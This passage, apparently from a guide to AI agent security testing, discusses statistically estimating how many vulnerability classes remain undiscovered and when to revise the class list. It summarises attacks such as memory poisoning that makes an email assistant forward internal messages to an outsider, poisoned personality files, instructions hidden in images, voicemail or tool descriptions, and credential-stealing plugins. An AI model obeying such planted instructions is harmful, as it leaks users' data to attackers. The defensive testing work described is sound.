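In one example, a fuzzer ran for a week on a program that handles images. It tried 973 million inputs, followed 5,392 paths and caused no crashes. By the Chao1 estimate, it could reach 5,408 paths in total, so it had found 99.7% of them. It had found 97.7% after one day, and an engineer could reasonably have stopped then.

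Böhme stresses that Good-Turing estimates hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Testers who send only text will never find an attack that works through an image, so their estimate could fall to zero while that whole class remained untested. No sample can include attacks on a feature that doesn't exist yet, either.

A developer with 60 findings also has far less data than Böhme did, and the estimates are less accurate with fewer inputs.

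### Why findings are not random draws

The formulas treat each finding as a random draw from a fixed pool, but a tester who gets one false note into an agent's memory will probably try several more. These repeats increase the number of findings without adding new classes. If 20 of the 60 findings are such repeats in the five largest classes, removing them raises the estimate from 6/60 (10%) to 6/40 (15%).

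Eriksson describes the same problem with butterflies. Members of a species gather in the same places, so treating days as independent is more realistic than treating specimens as independent. The company could likewise count test sessions instead of individual findings. If the 60 findings came from 20 sessions, and eight classes each appeared in only one session, the next session should reveal about 8/20, or 0.4, new classes on average.

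Automated attackers raise a related problem, because many of them learn from their successes. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Böhme and two colleagues, examined fuzzers that keep promising inputs and modify them. As such a fuzzer learns, its chance of finding a particular error can rise, so its earlier results are a poor guide to its later ones. The standard estimates of residual risk were systematically and substantially too low. Reaching the estimated level of risk might require running the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer.

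Sorting findings into classes can also lower the estimate. If a tester in a hurry files an odd finding under the nearest familiar class, a class that should have had one finding is left out of the count. Testers who have all read OWASP's list will also tend to look for what is on it.

Other biases make the estimate too high. Many bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, reject duplicate reports. If the company also discards them, too many classes will appear to have only one finding, which raises the estimate. Dividing classes more finely has the same effect. If each of the 60 findings were its own class, the estimated chance of a new class would be 100%. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) found that, in ordinary software, the standard estimate is substantially too high when some parts of a program run only if others do.

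For a team that keeps its duplicates and uses reasonably broad classes, the first group of biases probably matters more, so 10% is better read as a minimum than as a forecast. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one means only that the current testing has stopped producing new classes. The developer should try different testers or methods before concluding that the list is complete.

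### Where new classes come from

Incidents are the most convincing source, because they show that an attack works outside the laboratory. For example, Microsoft reports that investigators found 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace, some of which posed as trading bots and stole credentials. But developers can learn from an incident only after somebody has been harmed and noticed it.

Vulnerability reports often arrive earlier and are easy to search by component. If many reports concern a component that no listed class mentions, the list probably needs revising. But the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of classes, because each report describes a flaw in a particular product. All 99 MCP entries could in principle be ordinary software flaws that an existing class covers.

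Open-ended testing can find a class before anyone exploits it, as the testers did with the translation chain. A bug bounty adds people with different tools and habits, who can find what the testers' own methods miss. For example, an outsider's agent found the database flaw in McKinsey's Lilli. But a bounty can lose this advantage if it pays only for attacks in listed classes, because the company will then hear about few others. It is better to pay for any breach of the security policy, such as a contract reaching an outsider, regardless of the method.

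The developer needs somewhere to put findings that fit no class. An "unclassified" queue with an owner and a monthly review is enough. Each finding stays there until someone decides whether an existing defence and oracle can handle it, so nobody has to force it into the nearest class when it arrives.

### When to review the list

The table of required classes already gives conditions for reopening an exclusion, but those conditions apply only to classes that somebody has thought of. Some changes to the agent call for a wider review:

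| Change | Why it may create a new class | Example for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | It can bring in a new kind of content or cause a new kind of harm | A voicemail tool lets callers plant spoken instructions |
| New model | It may understand content that the old model ignored | A model that reads images can obey text in a photograph |
| New memory feature | It may store text where no test looks | A file describing the assistant's personality affects every reply |
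| New permission | An action that used to be harmless can become serious | Access to the whole company's calendars reveals confidential meetings |

These changes also make old results unreliable. Li and colleagues tested NemoClaw, a security-oriented version of such an agent, with the same attacks and surrounding software but different models. Poisoned files led to the attacker's action in 20% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 68% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results also differ between memory features. On OpenClaw, attacks on the file that describes the agent's personality, the easiest of the five kinds of file to poison, succeeded 71% of the time on average across three models.

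A small change to an agent's standing instructions can make a known vulnerability much easier to exploit. Bryan and colleagues planted a false instruction in the memory of a test email assistant, telling it to forward messages about internal code to an outsider. The attack worked on four of ten emails and failed on the others because the assistant hadn't checked its memory before replying. They then told the assistant to search its memory before answering any email, which many developers would consider an improvement, and the attack's success rate rose above 80%. This didn't create a new vulnerability class, but anyone who had rated memory poisoning a minor risk would have had to reconsider.

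Some new classes appear even when the agent hasn't changed, so the developer should also review the list at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months. Microsoft's revision took more than a year, and a developer who waited for it could have used MCP servers all that time with no class on the list for attacks specific to them.

A review doesn't need to add every published class. Of Microsoft's seven additions, two don't apply to the office assistant because it doesn't operate a screen or work with other agents. The module for malicious tool servers can cover supply chain compromise and MCP abuse, but it needs a new test in which the travel server's tool description includes instructions for how the assistant should use the translation server. Goal hijacking fits within indirect prompt injection. The remaining two, session context contamination and capability disclosure, both need new defences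 and new oracles. With the translation chain already on the list, the developer's score goes from 0|11 to 0|13.

Adding two classes to the list lowers coverage from one class in eleven to one in thirteen. The developer should therefore give the list a version number and a date, and report both with every coverage figure. When the list changes, recalculating older results against the new version keeps the comparison fair. Otherwise, a manager who judges the suite by its coverage percentage gives the developer a reason not to look for new classes.
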